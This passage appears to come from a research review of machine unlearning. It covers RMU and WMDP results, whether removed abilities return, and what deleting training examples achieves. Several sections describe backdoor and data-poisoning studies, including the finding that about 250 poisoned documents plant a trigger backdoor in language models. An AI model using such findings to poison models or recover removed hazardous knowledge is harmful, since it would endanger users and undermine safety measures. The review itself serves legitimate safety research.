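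The forget loss pulls the activations for all hazardous tokens towards one large, arbitrary target, which later layers have difficulty processing. Suppose a model has two activations per token and the target c·u is (6, 8). Before averaging, a hazardous token at (1, 2) adds a squared distance of 5² + 6² = 61 to the sum, and one that training has moved to (6, 7) adds 1. The retain loss keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values, and α sets its weight. RMU adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it.

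Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models. Their tests included MMLU, which covers a broad range of academic knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on each test.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

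SCRUB, an earlier unlearning method, left Zephyr-7B scoring 43.8% on biology, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score to 51.2% and nearly destroyed its ability to hold a conversation. RMU was more precise and preserved college biology scores, but it still removed too much, sharply lowering scores on introductory virology and computer security.

These results don't show how close RMU comes to the retrained model in Triantafillou and colleagues' definition, because Li and colleagues had no such model to compare with. A model that never saw hazardous biology might still beat 25% by using ordinary biology to rule out wrong answers. If so, a score near chance means RMU lowered performance too much, which would fit the damage to virology. A low score also doesn't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

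### Forget documents from outside the training data

Li and colleagues took their biology forget set from the scientific papers behind the questions, and their cybersecurity forget set from passages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They did not need to know whether the three models had trained on these texts, because RMU uses only the activations that a text produces now, and any text on the subject will produce some. By contrast, the certified removal method of Guo and colleagues subtracts the effect that an example had on the weights during training, so it makes no sense for an example the model did not train on. Triantafillou and colleagues note that researchers usually cannot inspect the training data of large models, and suggest broadening their definition to allow forget sets from outside that data.

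Newly written text can also serve as the forget set. For *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), researchers used a language model to write textbook-style passages on the hazardous subjects. These worked nearly as well as the WMDP experts' documents, and sometimes better. The results depend a good deal on the unlearning method, however. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) compares RMU and two other methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With textbook-style passages, one method lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 71% to 33%, while the other two lowered it only to about 60%. The method with the larger drop also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 64% to 45%.

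The forget set can also be very small. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, with longer training, random samples of 1%, 5% and 10% of the biology documents worked about as well for RMU as the full set. This result bears on how large the forget set must be relative to S_full, which Triantafillou and colleagues leave open. It also suggests that the documents serve mainly to identify which activations RMU should disrupt.

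### Whether data or policy defines the hazard

Yoon and colleagues class RMU as obfuscation and WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. Their main objection is that a request to forget hazardous knowledge expresses a policy about what a model should do, and the training data doesn't determine what that policy should cover. They give less weight to the difficulty of listing the documents.

Li and colleagues' choices support this. They focused on removing offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols would hurt legitimate users. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, since they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They also suggested that a company could give the unmodified model to approved virologists and security professionals, who need the hazardous knowledge for their work.

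Under Triantafillou and colleagues' definition, only the choice of B is a matter of policy. If two panels draw the line between bomb-making and ordinary chemistry differently, they will list different documents and get different reference models. But once a panel has made its list, how a model retrained without those documents would behave is a question of fact, as it is for a deletion request.

Deletion requests also involve a choice, because somebody decides which data to object to. The owner of a phone number can point to the file, whereas a behaviour requires a judgement about every document in the corpus. A behaviour can still have a retraining reference, although people can't state the target as precisely. Yoon and colleagues offer to accept "behaviour unlearning" as a term with its own guarantee, and the S_full definition could supply that guarantee.

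Triantafillou and colleagues object to such labels because "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" could refer either to what a developer puts into a procedure or to what the procedure achieves. Feeding documents to an algorithm may change nothing, remove the influence of those documents, or remove a whole concept. They instead use terms that describe the model the result should match.

### Behaviours without a list

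That model is hard to build because, as Triantafillou and colleagues concede, developers often cannot specify S_full. Even a nearly complete list may not be enough. A developer who found 950 of the 1,000 flattery documents would get a reference model that still flatters, and would conclude that the flattery should stay.

The reference model may also lack an ability the developer wants to keep. A model that never read any flattery might be unable to write a flattering letter on request, so matching it would remove too much for a developer who objects only to the tendency to flatter.

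Some abilities may have no S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, or finding the boundaries of objects in a picture, which a model could learn from almost any photographs. Deleting every example that supports it could mean deleting most of the dataset, so their definition excludes such abilities. Mathematical reasoning in language models may be similar, since Ruis and colleagues estimated that it depends less on individual documents than factual recall does. Hazardous capabilities probably draw on both specific documents and knowledge spread across the dataset. A developer might list the specialist virology papers, but a model can also work out part of their contents from general biology and ordinary reasoning.

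## The view that a learned ability cannot be cut out afterwards

Some researchers doubt that anyone can remove such abilities from a finished model, under any definition. They argue partly from what deleting data can achieve and partly from how a neural network stores what it has learned. This group overlaps with the researchers who work on untraining. Triantafillou co-wrote two of the papers below, and Alexander Matt Turner, her co-author on untraining, co-wrote a third.

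### Removing data and controlling outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by more than 30 researchers in machine learning, law and policy, sets out the doubts about erasing the influence of training data. The conference version has the same title but lists the authors in a different order (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025).

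Some of the information a model learns is stated in its training data, and some is only latent there. Suppose one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but no document contains that sentence for a developer to delete. Deleting either document would block the inference but also remove a fact that nobody objected to. Larger patterns, such as the concept of Spiderman or the knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule, draw on far more documents.

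Bogen and colleagues treat removal and suppression as different goals. Removal, by retraining without particular documents, works on discrete pieces of data. It cannot target patterns that a model learns across many of them, but suppression can, through further training or filters. They describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do.

Suppression is not a substitute for removal. If a law requires a company to remove someone's data from a model, the company probably can't comply by training the model not to repeat the data.

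Removing training data also doesn't guarantee anything about a model's outputs. A developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still have photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might work, but it would also remove much that the developer wanted to keep. CommonCanvas, an image generator, can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse even though its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. Those images included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse but no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him.

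A model's outputs also depend on information that users supply. Suppose a company retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of similar people. A user who enters the person's address and demographic details may still get a revealing guess about that person's health.

What people can do with a model's outputs depends partly on what they already know, which no change to the model can control. Someone may already have a recipe for a toxic molecule and need only an explanation of the steps they don't understand, or one detail that is innocuous by itself.

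Finally, unlearning has side effects. Removing one set of facts can change a model's answers about others, as when RMU damaged introductory virology.

The claim that removal cannot target patterns is too strong, because retraining without all 1,000 flattery documents in the invented corpus removes one. The examples support the narrower claim that developers often cannot tell which documents they would have to leave out. The CommonCanvas case is good evidence for this, since its developers did exclude the obvious pictures.

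### Supplying the ability again

Even a perfect list of the documents to erase may not be enough to remove an ability. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can regain removed knowledge through in-context learning, which means picking up a task or concept from the prompt without changing its weights.

They divide knowledge into "axioms", the basic facts, and "theorems", the concepts built from them. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, so that the model is just like one that never met it. The model still has every component of the concept, because it needs them for cats and zebras. A user can define "tiger" in a sentence, and the model can then reason about tigers as before:

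original model's answers about tigers ≈ new model's answers about tigers, given the definition

A model may also work out a removed concept, such as tigers, from what it still knows, such as "striped". The developer could remove "striped" as well, but the model would then get zebras wrong. Weakening its ability to reason would harm everything else it does. Blocking only the inferences that lead to tigers, however a user phrases the request, is an open problem.

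This argument applies even to the retrained model, so it counts against the best possible unlearning as well as current methods. Shumailov and colleagues apply it only to preventing dangerous uses, not to privacy. They support it with examples rather than experiments, and its strength depends on how much a user has to supply. A user can easily type a one-line definition but not a body of specialist knowledge, and an attacker who lacks that knowledge cannot provide it. But Shumailov and colleagues count information that a model can retrieve as part of its knowledge, so a model that can look things up may need less help from the user.

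### The argument from shared structure

The rest of the case concerns the network. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that brief further training quickly restores a removed ability, even in a model whose outputs closely match those of a model that never had it. One of the paper's authors has since argued that removal which is both cheap and lasting may be impossible in networks of the present kind. The steps of that argument have different kinds of support:

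| Step | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Training keeps whatever weights help to predict text. It does not sort them by ability. | Follows from the training objective |
| The weights come to hold a compressed form of the training data, and the same weights serve many behaviours at once. | Mostly intuition, with some measurements |
| Removing an ability means changing the structure that supports it, so the cost grows with the amount of structure. | Intuition |
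| Most unlearning methods change the weights only a little. They leave the structure in place, and brief training reconnects it. | Experiments show the quick return; the explanation is an inference |
| No cheap method will remove an ability for good. | A suspicion based on the methods tried so far |

The author compares the compressed form to a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to some question. For example, the numbers of heads and tails are enough to judge whether a coin is fair, so the order of the tosses can be discarded. But compression alone does not make removal hard. The running totals in Cao and Yang's systems are also compressed summaries, yet deleting an example from them is easy. The argument therefore depends on abilities being tangled together in the network's weights, which researchers have to check by measurement.

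Lee and colleagues have some evidence about cost. They trained small models on English and Korean text, or on arithmetic, and then suppressed the Korean, or the multiplication and division. Next they damaged every weight in the suppressed model:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × suppressed weight + α × β × random noise

α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the old weights shrink, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 before noise is added. The researchers repaired the damage by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. They used the suppressed model's outputs, so the repair restored what that model still did, such as English, but not Korean.

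Increasing α made the removed ability return more slowly under further training, but it also increased the compute needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired models resisted relearning as well as models that had never trained on the unwanted data, and the repair used 60–80% of the compute needed to train from scratch.

These results fit the argument, but they don't show that the compute needed to remove an ability is proportional to the structure behind it. The noise damages every weight, so the compute goes largely to repairing the abilities that should stay. Removing an ability that occupied a small part of the network could take just as much. A proper test would remove abilities of different sizes from the same model and compare the compute needed.

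### Harmful and useful abilities

If abilities share weights, removing a dangerous one could damage a useful one. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, studied this with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ability. They tried to remove the ability to write the programming language Perl from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B without harming its skill in Python and Bash.

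When Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved declined slowly at first and then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left hardly any room to stop at the right moment. Three of five further runs damaged Bash beyond the set limit before Perl had fallen far enough. Adding Bash to the retain set did not help, since all five new runs damaged Bash first. Proud and Fram also tested four methods that try to find the relevant weights or internal features before editing them. None clearly beat untargeted edits, which they attribute to the target and benign skills sharing weights.

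Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, found more separation. They paired hazardous and harmless prompts on the same topic, swapped the model's internal activity between the two, one component at a time, and measured how much its preference for the correct answer changed. In Qwen3-8B, the most important 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the total effect and the top 40% for about 79%, compared with 20% and 40% if the effect had been spread evenly. The hazardous abilities were therefore concentrated in some components, with smaller contributions spread across the rest.

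They also measured how much the directions of internal activity that distinguish hazardous prompts overlap with the directions that matter for general use. The overlap was between about 0.19 and 0.32, where 0 means none and 1 means that all the hazardous directions lie within the general ones. This leaves some room for a selective edit, but the overlap is still considerable, because two small sets of random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would hardly overlap at all.

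Changing 1% of the weights in the selected components lowered the average WMDP score from about 62% in the original model to 41.2%, and kept 96.1% of general performance. Changing 5% lowered the score only a little further, to 38.8%, and kept 91.8%. Both scores are well above chance, so the edited models still showed much of the knowledge. Further training restored more of it, though Das and Roy found that it returned more slowly than after other methods.

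The intuition about shared structure is partly right for these models, and better tools might separate abilities further. But no tool for editing networks can solve the separate problem of dual use, because the same knowledge often has both good and bad uses. A programmer who can recognise a security flaw can repair it or exploit it. Bogen and colleagues point out that high-school chemistry contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that a model for discovering drugs is useful because it lowers the expertise a person needs. Even if a network stored all its chemistry in one identifiable place, a developer would still have to decide how much chemistry the model should know.

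### How much of the case survives

Permanent removal may be more than a developer needs. If users can reach a model only through a company's website, they cannot retrain it, and suppression may be enough for many threats, a point accepted in the structural argument. Open weights, which anyone can download and alter, are the harder case. For these, Proud and Fram aim to make recovery as difficult as possible rather than impossible, since an attacker with enough compute could train a new model from scratch. By that measure, the slower return that Das and Roy report has some value, although a delay under their tests may not hold up against a more determined attacker.

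Isolated facts may also be easier to remove than skills. Proud and Fram ran the same kind of edit on invented facts about film directors and on Perl, varying which layers they changed. For the film facts, every choice of layers met the target without measured damage in at least two runs out of five. For Perl, editing a single layer succeeded in all five runs, but wider edits succeeded in two at most. The targets and stopping rules differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that facts depend on particular documents more than reasoning does. Removing facts can still damage related ones. In another of their tests, deleting selected components lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage related facts. After training on eight examples, each of the cleanly edited Perl models regained at least half of what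 it had lost.

Proponents of the structural argument sometimes go further and call the goal of lasting removal with little compute incoherent. Triantafillou and colleagues have a good answer to this. Their retrained model is a definite target however tangled the original weights are, because their definition doesn't require an ability to occupy a separate part of the network. As Yoon and colleagues argue for data deletion, a goal can be well defined and still be out of reach. Triantafillou and colleagues' answer does not cover abilities such as edge detection, which their definition excludes.

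### What the view recommends

If editing a finished model is unreliable, developers have to act earlier. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. They can also use a method such as gradient routing, which confines what the model learns about a chosen subject to weights that the developer can delete after training.

If a model already has the ability, Lee and colleagues recommend suppressing the ability and then distilling the model into a fresh or heavily damaged network. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little cost. In the small-model experiments, the method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. It worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. Hazardous knowledge became harder to restore, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU,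 a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained it too little, since the distillation used text equal to only 0.015% of the original corpus.

The remaining option is to filter the model's inputs and outputs. Shumailov and colleagues consider filters necessary even after perfect unlearning, because a user can put the missing knowledge into the prompt. But a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so the system as a whole still holds the information. A malicious user can also learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. Bogen and colleagues expect no filter to be perfect, and advise courts and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts. With open weights, the original developer cannot enforce a filter at all, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one.

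## Does deleting the examples delete what they taught?

If a phone number appears in only one document, all sides expect that a model retrained without that document won't recite the number. They disagree about behaviours that come from many sources. Yoon and colleagues hold that a deletion can succeed even if it leaves such a behaviour unchanged, while Triantafillou and colleagues want a few examples to be enough to remove the behaviour entirely. Bogen and colleagues expect the behaviour to survive deletion, and the structural argument implies that edits to the finished model that take little compute won't remove it either.

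Some of the experiments retrain models from scratch without the examples, which shows what perfect deletion does. Others apply faster methods to a model that has already been trained, so a bad result may come from the method rather than from deletion itself.

### Passages that survive retraining

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 passages. They then deleted those 50-token passages wherever they occurred and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

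The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. These include a library catalogue notice, a stock definition of dyslexia, and text that a genealogy site repeats on each page with only the surname changed. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for near-copies of a few of these passages, chosen at random, and found some for each one.

They also tried stricter filters, which deleted any stretch of text that shared a short run of tokens with one of the passages. When the run was five tokens long, the retrained model completed about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable sequences such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter deleted about 31% of the training data, while the exact filter had deleted 0.05%. The difference shows how much other text can overlap with what someone wants a model to forget, although one person's request would require deleting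 far less than clearing 150,000 passages did.

The first model was retrained without the exact passages, so their deletion was perfect by the retraining standard. Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a given text.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 210 billion tokens. Their model completed 74.4% of the passages exactly, although none of them was in its training data in that form. The two percentages are hard to compare because they come from different corpora, and the larger corpus may contain more near-copies. A model can also sometimes complete text that is newer than its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that some of 5,000 such Wikipedia passages registered as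 extractable from OLMo 2, a family of open models.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many altered versions of a recent text, some with half of the tokens replaced at random. No altered version contained a long run of the original, yet even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then recite the original exactly. A search for training documents that contain the text would have found nothing to delete. A model can therefore learn a single passage from many documents together, just as it can learn a skill.

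### Examples the model did not need

In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) looked for training examples that a model could do without. They estimated each example's influence, removed the examples with the lowest estimates, retrained the model and tested it on what they had removed. With their best estimator, they could remove about 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the retrained model still classified nearly all of the removed pictures as well as before. The figure was about 8,000 examples for SQuAD, a reading task in which the model picks the sentence of an article that answers a question.

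The low-influence pictures were most often planes, cars, ships and trucks, and less often cats, deer and horses. Kleiman and colleagues suggest that vehicles have distinct features that are easy to learn.

They used this result to process deletion requests faster by leaving low-influence examples out of the forget set before running an unlearning method. With leading methods from a 2023 unlearning competition, leaving such examples out of both the forget set and the retain set cut running time by up to half and hardly changed accuracy. A membership inference attack was right 50.9% of the time when the top-ranked method processed the whole forget set, and 50.7% of the time when they left out the 60% of examples with the least influence. Guessing would be right half the time, so the attack barely beat chance in both cases, and its results are weak evidence that the shortcut removes all influence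 of the deleted examples.

The size of the forget set also limits the shortcut. Accuracy on the removed pictures fell quickly once Kleiman and colleagues removed more than a few thousand, and on CIFAR-100, which has fewer pictures per class, performance suffered after fewer removals. Their mathematical guarantee holds only when the forget set is a small share of the training data. Like datamodel matching, the shortcut would also fail on the invented flattery corpus, where no single document influences the flattery.

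### Incomplete lists

A developer who discovers a fault in a model has usually found only some of the examples behind it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with two kinds of corrupted training data. In the first, they added a small white mark to 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 and gave all 500 the same label. The model learned to give that label to any picture with the mark, a fault known as a backdoor. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, so the model confused the two.

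They then varied the share of corrupted examples that the developer had identified, from 10% to 100%. Retraining without the identified examples had no effect on the backdoor, even when the developer had identified 80% of them. The model could still learn the whole behaviour again from the 100 marked pictures that remained, which were 0.2% of the training data. For the cats and dogs, retraining helped more as the developer identified more of the corrupted examples.

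One editing method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), did better than retraining. It finds weights that matter much more for the listed examples than for the rest of the data and shrinks them. SSD removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the marked pictures (50 of 500), which is good evidence that the aim of Triantafillou and colleagues is achievable. However, it lowered accuracy on other pictures by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10, and it did not reduce the confusion between cats and dogs.

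Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain such differences by how much the corrupted examples have in common, which they call regularity. Randomly mislabeled pictures have nothing in common, so one that the developer misses spoils only the model's answer for that picture. A backdoor is highly regular, so a few missed examples are enough to teach the model the rule, which it then applies to every marked picture. As the developer misses more examples, retraining without the known ones therefore fails more suddenly when the corruption is regular.

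Their own method, REM, works in four steps:

1. Add new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. Train the original part of the network away from the corrupted labels on the listed examples, which also damages its general accuracy.
3. Repair the damage by training on all the data, while sending the listed examples along a single path through the new neurons. This path is meant to absorb the corruption, including corruption from examples that the developer has missed.
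4. Discard the new neurons.

Schoepf and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 corrupted examples, using random mislabelling, confusion between two classes, and a backdoor. They listed between 10% and 100% of the corrupted examples. These are averages over all the tests for one small image classifier:

| Method | Correct answers on the corrupted examples | Correct answers on clean test pictures |
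| --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion, a successor to SSD | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining without the listed examples | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| NPO, which only trains the model away from the listed examples | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

The averages combine very different results. Potion works well against backdoors but ruins the model when the mislabelling is random. In a test with half of the backdoor examples listed, REM reduced the share of marked pictures that received the attacker's label from 99% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

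*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when the developer knows less than 80% of the corrupted data. REM seems to be an exception, at least for small image classifiers. These tests are also easier than removing flattery from a language model, because every corrupted picture has a correct label to restore.

Triantafillou and colleagues mention an experiment in which a language model that had unlearned the steps for theft could also lose the steps for making a bomb, although the forget set did not cover bombs. They interpret this as the model losing a general ability to respond harmfully. If so, the removal extended beyond the forget set, but it may have removed a tendency to give harmful answers rather than the knowledge of how to make a bomb.

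### Complete lists and imperfect methods

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned the training data of image classifiers and language models, then gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned examples. Some attacks were meant to make a model misjudge one chosen picture, or every review that mentioned a chosen word. Others were meant to lower its overall accuracy. No method undid every kind of attack, and a method that worked on one task could fail on another. *MUBox* (2025) likewise reports that success varies with the type and setting of the attack, even when the developer has identified all the poisoned data.

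This result counts against the eight methods and not against deletion, since retraining without the poisoned examples would have removed their influence.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a poison that leaves behaviour almost unchanged. They added random noise to some training examples, kept a record of the noise, and later checked whether the model still depended on it. For each example, they computed

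I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

Here ξ is the added noise and ε is its standard deviation. The gradient g gives the direction in which a small change to the clean example would raise the model's error fastest. ⟨g, ξ⟩ is large when g and ξ align, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. For a model that never trained on the noise, the values of I follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noise moves the centre above zero, and a successful deletion should move it back to zero.

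This measure separates data influence from disposition. The noise has little effect on accuracy, so a model can behave normally on every ordinary test and still contain a measurable trace of the examples. The measure also needs only one training run. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that many membership tests either are too weak to detect such traces or require hundreds of extra models for comparison.

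Unlearning methods can also remove too much. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned models with retrained ones example by example. When they deleted the nines from a set of handwritten digits, the other digits lost more accuracy, relative to retraining, the more they resembled nines in the model's internal representation. For a simple linear model, they derived the extra error on a retained example q after a method has raised the error on one deleted example f:

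extra error on q ≈ ⟨x_q, x_f⟩² × c × σ²

x_q and x_f are the features of the two examples, σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and c depends on the deleted example and on how long and how hard the method trains. If the overlap between the examples doubles, the extra error quadruples. An example with no overlap hardly suffers.

Dolgova and Stich trace the damage to a form of the missing targets problem that Georgiev and colleagues described, because the methods push the model towards random or incorrect answers on the deleted examples. Further training on the retain set can repair the model's answers on that set, but not necessarily on similar new examples. To address this, Dolgova and Stich train a small model on the retained examples most similar to the forget set and use its answers as targets. On CIFAR-100, this brought the unlearned model substantially closer to the retrained one.

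### How few examples can teach a behaviour

A retrained model can relearn a backdoor from examples the developer missed, so it matters how many examples the backdoor needs. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

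At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

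This suggests that the number of documents left after deletion matters more than the percentage found. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents and the developer finds 80% of them. The remaining 100 would be too few to teach the behaviour in these experiments. If the attacker plants 1,250, finding 80% leaves 250, which would probably be enough to give the retrained model the backdoor again. The threshold also differs between settings. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they had poisoned only 0.2% of their pictures, so a few dozen leftovers were apparently enough in their case.

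Souly and colleagues don't know whether a behaviour more complex than producing gibberish would need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed.

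A small set of documents can also teach a useful skill. In the training run described earlier, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the data with artificial school mathematics problems. The model solved such problems significantly better than a comparable model trained without them. It also solved some problems that required more steps than any in its training data. The comparable model is close to a retraining reference, so deleting the problems should remove the improvement, including on longer problems that are not in the forget set.

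Yoon and colleagues' derived capabilities are of this kind, and in this case deletion would remove one. But the test problems came from the same artificial family as the training problems, so the result does not show that deleting 0.09% of a corpus could remove mathematical ability in general.

### Support in the data and support in the weights

The number of training examples a behaviour depends on doesn't determine how many weights store it. Goel and colleagues measured the ratio of each weight's importance for the corrupted examples to its importance for the rest of the data. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 for the backdoor, but none reached 200 for the confusion between cats and dogs. This explains why SSD could remove the backdoor by shrinking a small number of weights, and why it failed to remove the confusion.

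Schoepf and colleagues suggest that random mislabelling is spread even more widely across the weights, because the mislabelled pictures have nothing in common. If they are right, a behaviour that depends on fewer examples can be spread across more weights. Each random mislabel depends on a single training example, so retraining without that example removes it, but the traces of many such mislabels are scattered through the network and hard to edit out. A backdoor depends on hundreds of examples, and retraining fails if the developer misses some of them, but an editing method may find it in a few weights.

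Memorised text may also be hard to find in the weights. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) challenges the idea that particular weights or mechanisms are dedicated to recitation. Only some tokens in a memorised passage depended on specific internal states, and those states were distributed and represented general features of meaning. The model produced the other tokens by ordinary prediction. Editing the finished model to remove a memorised passage can therefore change its behaviour elsewhere, so the lone phone number, the easiest case for retraining, could be difficult to remove this way.

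Developers can try to separate the two kinds of learning in advance. Example-tied dropout, a training method that Schoepf and colleagues included in their tests, gives every example its own path through a set of extra neurons, alongside neurons that all examples share. After training, the developer switches off the extra neurons, which removes much of what the model stored about individual examples. This raised accuracy on corrupted examples from 35.3% to 57.0% without requiring a list of them, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 89.9% to 88.0%.

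The method works on random mislabels but fails on backdoors, because the shared neurons learn whatever many examples have in common, whether that is a useful skill or a fault. This is a problem for any plan to remove a bad disposition by removing memorisation.

Ruis and colleagues' contrast between facts and mathematical reasoning concerns only the training data, so it does not establish where a network stores either.

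The table below shows what to expect from perfect retraining, depending on how the training data supports a behaviour. Faster methods often do worse, although some, such as SSD and REM, can do better when the list of examples to delete is incomplete.

| Support in the training data | Result of deleting the listed examples and retraining | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unusual example with nothing similar elsewhere | The behaviour disappears | The cat picture labelled "chair" |
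| One passage with near-copies elsewhere | The model may still recite it | Liu and colleagues: about 40% of passages survived |
| A typical example among many similar ones | Almost nothing changes | Kleiman and colleagues: about 5,000 pictures removed with little effect |
| A small set that teaches a general rule, with every example listed | The behaviour disappears, including on new cases | Goel and colleagues: retraining worked best once the list was complete |
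| The same small set, with some examples missing from the list | The behaviour stays if enough examples remain | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents were enough, 100 were not |
| A pattern that runs through much of the corpus | The behaviour stays unless the developer deletes a large part of the corpus, and perhaps even then | Liu and colleagues: counting in Roman numerals survived the loss of 31% of the data |

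## Does a model that no longer shows the knowledge still hold it?

Completely removing the influence of some training data can leave a behaviour unchanged. A model can also stop showing an ability in its answers while its weights keep much of what it learned from the training data. A low test score can result from either removal or suppression, so researchers have developed other tests to tell them apart.

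### Telling suppression from removal

The tests all rely on the idea that a model that has no knowledge of a subject can answer questions on it only after someone teaches it the subject. If a model regains the ability without that teaching, the ability was still in its weights.

| Test | What researchers do | Sign that the knowledge remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out facts | Train the model on some of the removed facts and ask about others | Accuracy rises on facts that the training did not cover |
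| Answer probabilities | Compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, whatever it would actually write | The correct answer still ranks first |
| Internal inspection | Look for the answer in the model's activations, or alter a few of its components | The answer is readable there, or a small alteration brings it back |
| Relearning speed | Train the model briefly on the subject, next to a model that never learned it | The unlearned model improves faster |

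After unlearning, a model can stop producing the right answer but still give it a higher probability than the wrong ones. In an invented example, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 before unlearning and each of three wrong answers 0.10. Afterwards it gives the right answer 0.004 and each wrong one 0.001. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to gibberish, so that is what a reader sees, but the right answer is still four times as likely as any wrong one.

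Relearning needs the comparison model because any model improves when it trains on a subject, including one that has truly lost it.

### Facts that the training did not contain

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that uses facts that can't be inferred from one another. Suppose a model has unlearned the birthdays of 100 people. Training it on 80 of them cannot teach it the other 20. If its accuracy on those 20 goes back up, the weights still held that information and the training restored the model's access to it.

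*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* tests several unlearning methods, including one that raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, one that trains the model on wrong answers, and RMU. The unlearning texts covered all the facts but did not use the test's multiple-choice format. For knowledge from pretraining, fine-tuning the unlearned model on some of these facts restored accuracy on the others to 88% of its original level. A model that scored 70% before unlearning would therefore return to about 62%, while guessing among four options would give 25%.

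These methods are now old, but the design still matters because it answers a common objection. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues point out that some tests add a lot of new information to the model, so a higher score may reflect what the model learned during the test. Testing the model on facts independent of that information rules out most of this effect.

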